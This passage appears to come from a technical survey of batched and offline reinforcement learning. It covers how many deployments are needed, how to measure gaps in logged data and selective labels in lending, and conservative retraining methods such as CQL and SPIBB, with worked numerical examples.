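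Sampling the same schedule repeatedly reduces the number of deployments with no trade-off. A method that tests many small variations at once doesn't get this reduction, because every variation counts as a new decision. Huang's team, by contrast, counts a mixture of many rules as one deployment. Which definition is appropriate depends on how the rules are checked. If one review can approve a whole mixture, Huang's count is the relevant one, but the reviewer has to make sure every rule in it is acceptable.

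None of these results gives the exact trade-off for many-step tasks with a limit on the batch size, so the question from 2022 still appears to be open. An operator has to estimate the trade-off from experiments, and recent experiments show that it depends on the method.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) divides a fixed budget of 50,000 runs in several ways, from 5,000 updates of 10 runs to 10 updates of 5,000. One task, visiting states as evenly as possible, is a form of exploration. Methods that learned only from the latest batch generally improved more slowly with larger batches. A method that reused all its old data did best, but it also updated after every run, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefits of reuse from those of frequent updates. The experiments also kept the algorithms' settings fixed, and large batches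 may need different ones.

*Two Clocks* (2026) reports a batch-size threshold in the training of language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Increasing the batch from 512 to 1,536 responses required little extra data, but larger batches used data less and less efficiently. The estimated threshold fell from about 9,000 responses to about 2,000 as the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model, increased. At the higher learning rates, performance with small batches declined or collapsed late in training, and the large batch finished ahead. These results come from updates during training, with no users involved, so they are only indirect evidence about live deployments. They suggest that an operator can often enlarge a small batch with little extra data, and should test for the size at which this stops being true.

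### Starting small and letting deployments grow

Most of the bounds above concern only the quality of the final policy. *Regret* measures how well the system treats people while it learns, by totaling the reward lost compared with using the best policy from the beginning.

A learning system can't achieve low regret with only a few deployments of equal size. A first policy chosen without data loses reward in proportion to how long it runs. The best achievable regret over T interactions is typically of order √T, so to match that, the first deployment can't be much longer than √T interactions. If all deployments have the same length, there have to be about √T of them. A million interactions would require about 1,000 deployments of 1,000 each. Qiao and Wang conclude that studies of regret should drop the requirement of equal sizes.

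An operator needs far fewer deployments if their sizes can differ. For bandits, where each interaction is separate, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) cites results showing that about log log T batches are enough for √T regret over T interactions, up to logarithmic factors. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, that is between four and five batches for a million requests, and squaring the number of requests adds one more. An operator can therefore start with a short deployment, while the policy is most likely to be bad, and lengthen later ones as the evidence improves.

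The minimum number of batches is higher for many-step tasks. Qiao and Wang prove that an algorithm with the best possible regret in a linear Markov decision process needs at least on the order of H/log_d(T) + log log T batches. The first term reflects the maze argument, and the second comes from the additional batches needed to keep regret low.

Related methods with a low *switching cost* change their policy rarely but may do so after any run. A common rule is to update whenever the amount of relevant data, such as records of a particular action, doubles. Collecting 10,000 records of that action then triggers only 13 updates. Zhang and Zanette report that the best such algorithm needs on the order of H × S × A × log log K policy changes, where H is the number of steps in a run, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and K is the number of runs. With 20 steps, 100 states and five actions,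 H × S × A is already 10,000.

Even a method that makes fewer policy changes could be hard to operate. Huang and colleagues object that nobody can prepare and test a new policy the moment an algorithm requires one. Under a doubling rule, the changes also come closest together at the start, when the system has the least data and reviewers probably need the most time.

Gazi and colleagues point out that if a deployment's only purpose is to supply data for later learning, its best policy explores without regard to its own reward. Low regret is therefore not always the right goal for a single deployment. The goal of supplying data conflicts with serving current users well. Gazi and colleagues call it an open problem whether other ways of improving a system between deployments create further conflicts.

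### Designing one exploration policy from old records

Existing records can sometimes make several rounds of exploration unnecessary. Zhang and Zanette use such records to design one exploration policy, deploy it without changes, and then compute the final policy from both the old and new data.

The method first counts how often each state and action led to each next state. It keeps the transitions with at least about H² records, ignoring constants and logarithms, where H is the number of steps in the task. For a 20-step task, that is 400 records. It redirects all other transitions to an artificial end state that gives no reward, so the reduced model includes only routes with enough data.

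The method then simulates exploration on this map, without collecting real data, and gives a bonus for visiting state-action pairs that the simulation has rarely tried. This produces a series of policies, and the exploration policy chooses among them with equal probability. The bonus is a form of *optimism*, which scores poorly known actions highly so that the system tries them. The end state is a form of *pessimism*, which gives a low score to anything the data don't support. Together they direct the system to learn more about states it has already learned to reach.

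The threshold of H² doesn't depend on the accuracy the operator wants. A few hundred records of a transition are enough to plan a route through it, but too few to choose between two policies of nearly equal value. The new deployment collects the additional data needed for that choice. The amount grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so halving ε requires four times as much new data but no more old data.

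One deployment can then find a policy nearly as good as the best one that stays on the reduced map. If the old records cover all the routes that matter, this deployment can replace a series of exploratory rounds. If they cover only the first 12 steps of the 20-step maze, it can improve decisions within those steps, but the last eight still need about two more deployments of 10,000 runs. With no old records, the approach fails. Zhang and Zanette cite a proof that a single fixed policy starting with no records can't reliably find a good policy with any practical amount of data.

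The guarantee also assumes that the number of states and actions is finite and that the old records are independent. Logs from a deployed system usually consist of whole runs in which each step depends on the one before, so 400 records from a handful of users may contain much less information than 400 independent ones.

The threshold can also hide rare harm. Suppose the old data contain 100,000 uses of an action that causes an accident once in 1,000 uses. That gives about 100 recorded accidents, fewer than the 400 needed for the map, so the method replaces the accident with the artificial end state and keeps the action's other outcomes. The end state comes up in only 0.1% of simulated uses, so it does little to reduce how often the exploration policy takes the action, and in the real deployment the action still causes an accident once in 1,000 uses. An operator with a hard limit on accidents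 has to rule out such actions before the method designs its policy.

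## Finding gaps in the data and deciding which to fill

The gap in the example service's records is easy to see, because nobody has ever received answer C. A larger system may have thousands of actions and face situations that never repeat exactly, so its operator needs a way to measure what the records cover. The operator must then choose which gaps to explore, since few services have the resources to fill them all.

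### Full, low and zero support

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) defines full support relative to the new policy that an operator wants to assess. The logging policy has *full support* if, in every situation, it had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take there. An action has *zero support* in a situation if the logging policy could never take it there, and *low support* if the logging policy could take it but rarely did.

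Suppose the service's logging policy chose A with 98% probability and B with 2%. It has full support for any policy that uses only A and B, although it rarely chose B, and zero support for C.

An absence of records doesn't prove zero support. If the logging policy gave C to one request in 100,000, a deployment of 10,000 requests would have a 90% chance of containing no C. The records would look the same as they do now, but C would eventually appear if the policy stayed in place.

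In tasks with many steps, the operator has to check which situations the data covers, as well as which actions. For example, a machine that always shuts down at 80°C leaves no records of what any action does at 90°C.

Zero support is common in practice. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a recommendation service with a large catalogue may give only a small percentage of its items any chance of appearing. A language model that answers in nearly the same way every time creates a similar problem. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which describes improving a language model through a series of A/B tests, suggests prompting the model to pick its tone, emoji use and response length at random during data collection. The records then cover more kinds of answer, but the operator has to correct for the different policy that produced them.

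### Counts, probabilities and effective sample size

The simplest measure of coverage is a *visit count*, the number of times each action appears in each situation. It works when there are few situations, or when the operator can group similar ones. Broad groups can hide gaps. If all 200 people who received answer B were experienced users, a count that combines experienced and new users won't show that B is untested on new ones. Dividing users into narrower groups leaves fewer records in each. For example, ten yes-or-no facts about each user make 1,024 groups, so 10,000 requests spread across three possible answers average about three records per combination of group and answer.

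*Recorded action probabilities* show directly when an action has zero probability, and the operator can read them from the policy before collecting any data. If the operator doesn't save them and estimates them later with a statistical model, the estimate may be positive for an action the system could never take.

Probabilities can also be misleading when an action has several parts. A shop might always pair a low price with a short advertisement and a high price with a long one. Both prices and both lengths would be common in its records, but a low price with a long advertisement would have zero support. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) warns that, in its own data, overlap in each part of the action does not establish overlap in the combinations.

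*Effective sample size* estimates how many of the records are useful for assessing a particular new policy. Each record gets a weight w, the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the probability under the logging policy. The usual formula is

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The formula gives a small result if a few records have most of the total weight. The table shows the results for four policies the service might try next.

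| New policy | Effective sample size | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 9,800 | 1 |
| A for half, B for half | 784 | 1 |
| B for everyone | 200 | 1 |
| A for half, C for half | 9,800 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how this measure fails. The effective sample size is high because the records of A have equal weights, but there are no data on half of the new policy's decisions.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected value of the average weight is 1 minus the share of the new policy's decisions that have zero support, which they call the *support divergence*. An average weight of 0.5 therefore means that half the decisions have no support. The operator needs only the recorded probabilities of the actions taken to calculate the average weight.

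When some supported actions are very rare, the average weight can be far from its expected value by chance. If the logging policy's smallest nonzero probability is 1%, the paper's guarantee requires over seven million records to put the estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence. That bound is very cautious, since in the paper's experiments the averages over ten runs came within about 1% of the correct value with at most roughly 200,000 records.

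### Measures for situations that never repeat

Two camera images are almost never identical, so nearly every image would have a visit count of 1. The measures below instead rely on similarity between situations, and each can fail if it measures similarity badly.

*Feature-covariance measures* describe each situation as a list of numbers, its *features*, and check whether the records vary in every direction those numbers allow. Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, define coverage as

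coverage = 1 / trace[ (Λ + λI)⁻¹ ]

Here Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all recorded situations, φ is a situation's feature vector, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse defined. If every situation has its own feature, the formula becomes

coverage = 1 / [ sum over situations of 1 / (N + λ) ]

where N is the visit count. The least-visited situations dominate the sum. Applied to the three answers with λ = 1, it gives a coverage of about 1. Another 10,000 uses of A would leave that almost unchanged, while ten uses of C would raise it to about 10.

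When cases share features, records of one count as partial coverage of another. If the features are "takes drug X" and "takes drug Y", records of patients who took each drug alone count as coverage of patients who take both. This is reasonable if the drugs' effects add up, but dangerous if the drugs interact.

Neural networks can learn their own features, and these may omit something that was never tested in the old records. A network trained only on adults may ignore age and so treat a child as a familiar case. In *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) call a network's loss of uncertainty about some features *feature blindness*. They warn that adding optimism afterwards is then not enough to ensure exploration.

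*Ensemble disagreement* compares the predictions of several models trained from different random starting points. The models usually agree where data are plentiful and often disagree where data are sparse. The method requires no count or explicit definition of similarity, so it is convenient for images and robots.

However, the models can all agree and be wrong. They usually share a design and learn from the same records, so they may extend the same false pattern. Suppose five models represent each answer by its length and tone, and C resembles A in both. All five will probably agree on a success rate near 60% for C, even if the true rate is 20%. Adding more models of the same kind won't reveal the error. The recorded probability of C is zero, which would at least show that the records contain no data on C.

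*Density and novelty scores* measure how unusual a situation is compared with the records. Su and colleagues measure the novelty of a batch by *cosine distance*, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall magnitude. By that measure, a machine with a speed of 10 and a temperature of 40 is in the same state as one with a speed of 20 and a temperature of 80. An unusual situation may also be irrelevant, such as a camera image with a new background colour. A score based only on situations would miss answer C, because the service's requests are all alike and only the answer is new.

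### Gaps that persist by themselves

Some gaps remain no matter how long a system runs, because its decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes the same pattern in hiring and bail. This pattern is called *selective labels*, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. In medicine, only patients who are tested get a definitive diagnosis, so a patient whom a model wrongly scores as low-risk may not get the test that would have shown the mistake.

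Wrongly rejecting an applicant, like underrating any action, produces no data that could correct the model. Pacchiano and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling false rejection.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves how bad this can get with a small example. All applicants would repay, and 90% of them belong to the first of two types. The model has a single parameter, θ, between 0 and a maximum B. A larger θ raises the predicted repayment rate for the second type and lowers it for the first. With complete data, retraining would set θ to 0, and the bank would accept everyone.

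If the bank starts with θ even slightly above 0, it accepts only the second type. All of them repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ to B, as far from the right value as possible. With B at 5, the model gives the first type a 0.7% chance of repaying. The model is deliberately crude and can't give both types a high score, but the loop of lending and retraining fails even though the population never changes.

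Evaluation on the same records may not reveal the error either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models on approved applicants gave misleading estimates of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Lenders have long used *reject inference*, which fills in rejected applicants' missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from accepted applicants, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains. Reweighting needs some accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, so it can't fill in outcomes for a group that never receives loans. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain every relevant fact about each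 person. They suggest using experts' judgements where experts decide consistently, which helps only if those judgements are right.

Valdrighi's team instead assumes a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and trains against the worst case within it. For a linear scoring model, the distance between the resulting model and one trained on complete data is, after one round of retraining, at most

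(R / γ) × average of [ range width for rejected applicants, 0 for accepted ones ]

R limits the size of the features, and γ measures how sharply the training loss curves. If the bank rejects 40% of applicants and the ranges for their missing outcomes are 0.5 wide, the average width across all applicants is 0.2. Narrowing the ranges to 0.1 reduces the average to 0.04. In lending simulations, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with all outcomes visible. However, it depends on the ranges being correct, and they have to be based on knowledge from a source other than the missing outcomes.

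The bank can also collect those outcomes. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) show that data from a fixed cut-off score can be insufficient to correct that cut-off, and propose deciding partly at random so that no type of applicant is excluded. Each loan made this way may lose money, and a default can also hurt the borrower.

Pacchiano's team tries to grant these loans more selectively. Its method, PLOT, takes some of the applicants the model would reject, temporarily labels them as having repaid, and retrains a copy of the model. If the copy predicts repayment, the bank grants the loan. A few similar applicants who defaulted will outweigh the invented label, so the method explores mainly where the bank has little data.

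The team tested PLOT on predicting high incomes, predicting successful marketing calls and recognising handwritten digits. Among cases the ordinary model rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept one that deserved acceptance as one that didn't. It matched or beat the alternatives on total reward, but it accepted every case in the first batch, so a real bank would need a cheaper way to start.

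### Retraining when some actions have zero support

Sachdeva's team studied what happens when an operator ignores zero support and retrains anyway. A common way to estimate a new policy's performance from old records is *inverse propensity scoring*:

estimate = average of [ w × reward ]

The weight w is the ratio of action probabilities used to compute effective sample size. The estimate is correct on average if the logging policy has full support. Otherwise, unsupported actions contribute nothing to the sum, which amounts to assuming each has a reward of 0.

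The effect depends on which numbers the operator assigns to success and failure, even when they express the same preferences. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, a policy that gives everyone C gets an estimate of 0, the worst possible. The estimate is still 0 if a success scores 0 and a failure −1, but that is now the best possible. A then scores −0.4 and B −0.36, so retraining selects C for everyone.

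Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited records, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by

(highest reward − lowest reward) × largest support divergence of any candidate policy

They compared several remedies:

- *Action restriction* forbids every action with zero support.
- *Reward extrapolation* fills in the missing rewards, either with the lowest possible value or with a model's predictions. A related method, *doubly robust* estimation, uses a model's predictions everywhere and corrects them where there are records.
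- *Policy restriction* lets the new policy use unsupported actions, but for no more than a fraction κ of its decisions. The average weight provides the check.

For the experiments, the team converted a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card transactions into records of decisions with up to about 80% of actions unsupported. Action restriction did badly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Filling in the lowest reward was usually worse than using a model's predictions. Policy restriction and doubly robust estimation both did well, but when the team gave the prediction model fewer features, the methods that relied on it did much worse. Policy restriction was unaffected because it doesn't use a prediction model.

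Another disadvantage of action restriction in a deployment loop is that, after many rounds, the system has to rerun every earlier policy on each new request to find out which actions have support. Policy restriction needs only the probabilities already recorded, and Sachdeva and colleagues recommend it for most uses.

Its parameter κ limits how often the new policy enters the gaps, but not how much damage it does there. With κ at 5%, the service could give C to 500 of its 10,000 requests, which is the number its 57% floor allows. If C could seriously injure someone, 5% might be far too high.

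### Using uncertainty in both retraining and collection

These remedies reduce the harm from gaps but don't determine where the system should collect data next. MUSBO, from Su and colleagues, measures uncertainty both to reduce that harm and to choose where to collect data. Like BREMEN, it trains policies in imagined runs.

1. Deploy the current policy, adding random variation to its actions where predictions are poor, and record a batch. The first policy acts at random.
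2. Train five neural networks on all the records so far to predict the next state. These generate the imagined runs.
3. Train three separate networks that predict a distribution over next states. These serve only to estimate uncertainty, so that errors are less likely to pass from one group to the other.
4. Start the new policy from the one that collected the data, and let it act in imagined runs.
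5. For each imagined step, pick two of the three uncertainty networks at random and calculate

 weight = exp(−α × disagreement)

6. Multiply that step's effect on the policy by the weight, and update the policy with a limit on how much it can change. Repeat steps 4 to 6, then deploy.

The disagreement is the total absolute difference between the two predicted next states. Su's team set α to 0.028 in every task. If the two networks agree exactly, the weight is 1 and the step counts in full. A disagreement of 10 reduces the weight to about 0.76, and a disagreement of 100 to 0.06.

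The theory behind the weight uses the model's true error, which the operator doesn't know for imagined states. Disagreement between networks is a substitute, so two networks that are wrong in the same way produce a weight of 1. The weight also shrinks updates from bad outcomes as well as good ones, so the policy learns less when an imagined step in an uncertain region ends badly.

During collection, MUSBO takes the action its policy would normally choose, adds a little constant noise, and then adds further noise with a standard deviation of

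ζ = largest prediction error among the uncertainty networks

Large errors therefore produce large changes in behaviour. The policy's intended actions lie between −1 and 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 would often exceed them. The rule adds the most noise where the system has the least information about the consequences.

The formula for ζ is also hard to use on a physical machine because it compares the predicted next state with the real one, which is known only after the machine acts. A simulator could calculate that state in advance, but a live system would need a substitute, such as the error from the previous step or the disagreement between networks.

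Su and colleagues compared MUSBO with BREMEN on five simulated robot tasks, using 5 or 10 deployments and 250,000 or 500,000 total steps. In the larger experiments, MUSBO scored 550 on Cheetah-Run by its second deployment, while the other methods needed four or five to reach that score. MUSBO also learned a useful policy for the one-legged hopper, but BREMEN did not. With half the data, MUSBO's advantage on the hopper appeared only around the eighth and ninth deployments.

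MUSBO's batches also differed more from earlier data than BREMEN's did. On Cheetah-Run, the average cosine distance between states in the fifth batch and earlier states was 0.941 for MUSBO and 0.858 for BREMEN. This distance does not measure whether the new states were useful.

In an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a method to separate their effects, the weight alone improved reward more than the collection rule alone, while the collection rule did more to improve the learned model's accuracy. Using both gave the best results. This is encouraging for an operator who can't accept noisy actions, because the weight affects only retraining and adds no noise to the system's actions.

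Su's team doesn't report whether collection caused harm, such as falls or damage, or how much the noise reduced reward. The experiments show that the rule finds informative data in simulators, but they give no evidence that it is safe to use on people or equipment. Other methods hold exploration to a target uncertainty level instead of adding more noise as uncertainty grows.

### Which gaps are worth filling

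A system that collects data wherever its prediction error is high can end up in regions where more data isn't useful. If an outcome is partly random, some error remains no matter how many records the system collects. Even when more data would fill a gap, filling it may not affect which policy the operator should choose.

A gap is worth filling if the new data could change which policy is chosen and the likely benefit exceeds the loss from collecting it. Leaving B aside, suppose the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that C succeeds 40% of the time and a 20% chance that it succeeds 70% of the time. Trying C on 500 requests would produce, on average, 70 fewer successes than using A. The operator would then almost certainly know which rate is right.

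If C turns out to be better, the service gains ten successes per 100 later requests. Averaged over both possibilities, the gain is two per 100, which makes up for the 70 successes lost in the trial after 3,500 further requests. Over the 20,000 requests still to come, the expected gain is 400 successes before subtracting those 70. But if the operator knew that C's success rate was at most 58%, no result could justify choosing C over A, and the trial would be a waste even though C has no records.

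Even a large amount of old data doesn't help if it leaves out the actions the system needs to learn about. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which every old record shows action 3, which was best in the old environment, but action 1 is best in the new one. The old records contain nothing about actions 1 and 2, so the loss from exploration grows at the same rate however many records there are.

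The simplest way to fill gaps is to act at random in a small part of the service. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026) describes a dispatch system for a marketplace with about 4,000 regions. Every two hours, the system picked 0.5% of them, or about 20, for data collection. For roughly two days, it chose every action in the selected regions at random. After retraining, it collected data for about two more days, choosing at random half the time and following the learned policy the other half.

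Choosing actions at random gives every action some support in the data, and the small number of regions limits how many people this affects. The system collected about 864,000 data points a day, but a situation that makes up one in 100,000 of these would produce about nine records a day, spread across all the possible actions. Random choice alone therefore fills rare gaps slowly.

Targeted collection sets a required number of records for each situation and action, then looks for the policies that meet those requirements fastest. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, show that the minimum number of runs is about

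the smallest possible value of [ largest ratio of records required to chance of a visit per run ]

where the operator can vary the mixture of policies to make the largest ratio small. If even the best policy reaches a situation in only 1% of runs, 400 records take about 40,000 runs. Gaps on the same route are cheaper to fill together. Two that a single policy always passes through need 400 runs for 400 records each, while two on separate routes need 800.

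The CovGame algorithm finds suitable policies by changing the reward after every run. It gives more reward for visiting situations with few records than for visiting those it has already seen often, so the system keeps moving towards the gaps in the data.

A second algorithm, PRINCIPLE, limits this search to gaps that could affect the final choice. It keeps a cautious estimate of how well the best policy performs and ignores policies that look worse than that. The data required to rule out a policy grow with 1/Δ², where Δ is how far the policy falls short of the best one. Ruling out a policy that is 20 percentage points worse than the best therefore takes about a hundredth as much data as ruling out one that is two points worse.

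This saving depends on a fixed goal. For projects whose goal may change, Al-Marjani's team has another version, which covers each situation in proportion to how easily a policy can reach it. Both versions assume a finite number of states and actions, and neither includes a performance floor or a limit on harm. PRINCIPLE also needs data on every action in every situation before it can narrow the search, which is unacceptable if one of those actions is dangerous.

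Wagenmaker and colleagues instead use examples of human behaviour to narrow the search. They argue that a robot asked to fetch a cup should try different cups rather than wave its arm or pick up a plate. Their method trains a model to predict what an expert would do, given what the robot has already tried and how much new coverage its next movements should add. During deployment, the operator asks for high coverage, and the robot chooses expert-like actions it hasn't tried.

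This can be much faster than plain imitation. If experts picked the left-hand cup 95% of the time and the right-hand cup 5% of the time, a robot that copied those frequencies would take 20 attempts on average to try the right-hand cup. A robot that takes its earlier attempts into account could try it on the second attempt. The method outperformed standard imitation in simulations and on a real robot arm. It depends on the demonstrations containing a useful range of behaviour, so it would never try an action such as answer C if no expert had used anything like it.

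## Retraining on logged data without trusting the gaps

Some gaps will remain in the next batch of records, however carefully an operator chooses which ones to fill. When retraining, the operator shouldn't let guesses or a few lucky trials determine the policy. The operator can guard against this when estimating values, turning those values into a policy, or just before release.

### Penalising the value of poorly covered actions

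One simple penalty lowers an action's reward when it has few records. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, describe a method that uses

adjusted reward = average recorded reward − κ / √N(s, a)

where N(s, a) is the number of records of action a in state s, and the operator chooses κ. The choice can be delicate. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, tested the method on a small grid in which a robot-like agent has to reach a goal. It worked well with κ at 0.003. At 0.002 or below, the penalty had almost no effect, and at 0.004 or above, the agent stayed away from the goal because there were few records from nearby.

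*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, doesn't need counts, so it also works with neural networks. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to ordinary training:

1. Take a sample of records. For each one, compute the target r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take next.
2. Measure the squared error between Q(s, a) and the target.
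3. Compute a penalty: α × (average Q of the actions the current policy would take in the recorded states − average Q of the actions in the records).
4. Adjust the network to reduce the penalty plus half the average squared error.
5. Shift the policy towards actions with higher Q, and repeat.

The penalty pushes down the scores of actions the new policy would take and pushes up the scores of recorded actions. If these are the same actions, the two effects cancel. If the policy relies on an action with few records, the squared error does little to counter the downward push.

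The example service is simple enough to solve exactly. If π(a) is the new policy's probability of giving answer a, and π_log(a) is that answer's share of the records, the scores settle at

Q(a) = recorded success rate − α × [ π(a) / π_log(a) − 1 ]

For a policy that gives everyone B, the ratio for B is 1/0.02, or 50, so B loses 49α. With α at 0.001, B's score falls from 64% to 59.1%, and A's rises from 60% to 60.1%. Training would then move the policy back towards A, which shrinks the penalty on B. The two scores are equal when B gets about 80% of requests, or about 10% with α at 0.01.

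Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average score over the policy's own actions is a lower bound on the policy's true value. A single action's score may still be too high, as A's is here. The required α shrinks as data accumulate, but it also depends on how much the rewards and transitions vary, which an operator rarely knows exactly.

The proof assumes that the records contain every action the policy might take. Answer C breaks that assumption because it isn't in the records, so its ratio would divide by zero. In a plain table of scores, C's score could fall without limit. In a neural network, C's score also depends on what the network has learned about A and B, so it's hard to predict how far it will fall.

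On many simulated tasks, CQL reached two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. But it penalises a policy for differing from the one that produced the records, even if that one was bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random records for two simulated robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random records rose. This may be because the penalty for always taking an expert action is α if that action makes up half the records, but 9α if it makes up a tenth.

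Penalties based on estimated uncertainty can also fail to rule out actions that have no data. Scholl's team tested a method that subtracts a multiple of each value's estimated standard deviation, and it sometimes chose actions with no records. The team had to add a rule that sets the probability of those actions to zero where possible, which greatly improved the results. MUSBO's update weight has a similar weakness, because networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

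### Copying the baseline where records are few

Scholl and colleagues distinguish methods that lower the estimated values of uncertain actions from methods that restrict which policies the system may learn. Laroche's team proposed a method of the second type, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB). "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline policy, which they assume also collected the data.

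1. Count the records of each action in each state. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N records as uncertain.
2. Build a model of the task from the recorded frequencies and average rewards.
3. In each state, give the uncertain actions exactly the probabilities they have under the baseline.
4. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
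5. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate steps 3 and 4 with a state that has four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | At least N records? | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | no | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | no | 20% | 20% |

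Action 4 looks best, but it has too few records, so SPIBB doesn't use it more often. The relaxed version of SPIBB may reduce an uncertain action's probability but never raise it. This version has no safety guarantee, but it was safer and performed better than the original in most of the team's experiments.

In the example service, the baseline is the policy that gave A to 98% of requests and B to 2%. If N is 500, B is uncertain and keeps its 2%, so the policy doesn't change. If N is 100, B has enough records and gets every request. C gets no requests in either case.

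SPIBB's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true value of the new policy ≥ true value of the baseline − ζ

where the allowed loss is

ζ = [4 · V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[ (2/N) × ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) ] − estimated improvement

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible return, and the estimated improvement is the gain over the baseline that the fitted model predicts. Leaving that gain aside, the N required for a chosen ζ is

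N = 32 · V_max² × ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) / [ζ² · (1 − γ)²]

Halving the allowed loss quadruples N. N also rises steeply for longer tasks, where γ is closer to 1. The term 2^S makes N grow roughly in proportion to the number of states.

These values of N are far larger than anyone uses. The grid in Laroche's experiment has 25 states, four actions, a γ of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 33 million records of each state-action pair that the new policy may change. The team mostly set N between 5 and 100. At N = 20, the first term of the formula allows a loss of 128, but the actual loss cannot exceed 0.4, because the baseline scores 0.4 and no policy can score below zero.

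Scholl and colleagues likewise found that the bounds are useful only with huge amounts of data. *More for Less* (2023) derives a smaller N for the same guarantee. On the same grid, its best method needed about half as much data as SPIBB to start improving on the baseline. Even so, the case for using SPIBB in practice has to rest mostly on experiments.

### What happened when SPIBB copied the baseline

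In the grid experiment, an agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The best possible policy scores 0.6. Laroche's team generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 runs under the baseline, trained a policy on each, and measured its true performance. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the mean performance of all the trained policies and of the worst 1%.

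Ordinary training improved on the baseline's 0.4 on average, but it often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in thousands of runs, and a single lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. The worst 1% of SPIBB's policies did at least as well as the baseline in almost every setting, but fell slightly short when N was low and the dataset had only ten runs. With N at 20, SPIBB was safe throughout and still came close to the best policy on large datasets.

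The team then generated random tasks to see when this caution helps. With a baseline 90% of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of cases. With a baseline only 10% of the way, ordinary training was also safe, and it did better than the SPIBB methods on small datasets because they copied the bad baseline instead of using the data to replace it.

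States almost never repeat exactly in the helicopter simulation, so the team replaced counts with a sum of similarities between each state and the recorded ones. SPIBB improved the average result when N was at least 1, and the worst 10% of results when N was at least 8. Ordinary deep Q-learning had a worse average than the baseline, and the worst 10% of its results received the lowest possible score. SPIBB's guarantee doesn't cover this similarity-based version, and the similarity measure can fail in the same ways as other measures of coverage.

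### Allowing small changes and pooling records

SPIBB treats 499 records as too few and 500 as enough. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this cut-off with a budget for each state. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, may change any action's probability as long as

sum over actions of [ e(s, a) × change in probability ] ≤ ε

Here e(s, a) is an error estimate that shrinks as 1/√N(s, a), so a change of the same size uses more of the budget where records are few. A fast version of the algorithm moves probability from the worst action to the one with the largest gain per unit of budget, until the budget runs out.

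With one of the paper's error formulas and δ at 0.05, the error per unit of probability is about 0.03 for A and 0.22 for B. An ε of 0.03 therefore lets the service move 12% of its requests from A to B, raising B's share from 2% to 14%. Because each request is a single step and B looks better than A, the theory limits the loss to three percentage points, about the distance to the 57% floor. C has no records, so its error is infinite.

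In random tasks with a strong baseline, Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on both average performance and safety. Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed Soft-SPIBB was provably safe in longer tasks. Their proof assumed that the average uncertainty one step later is less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty.

Scholl's team refuted this with a task in which one state leads to n final states with equal probability. Each final state has only about 1/n of the first state's records, so its error estimate is about √n times larger. With γ at 0.95, two final states are enough to break the assumption. The team restored the guarantee by also requiring the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline in every state, according to the baseline's estimated values. But a different variant, with no guarantee, performed best in the team's experiments.

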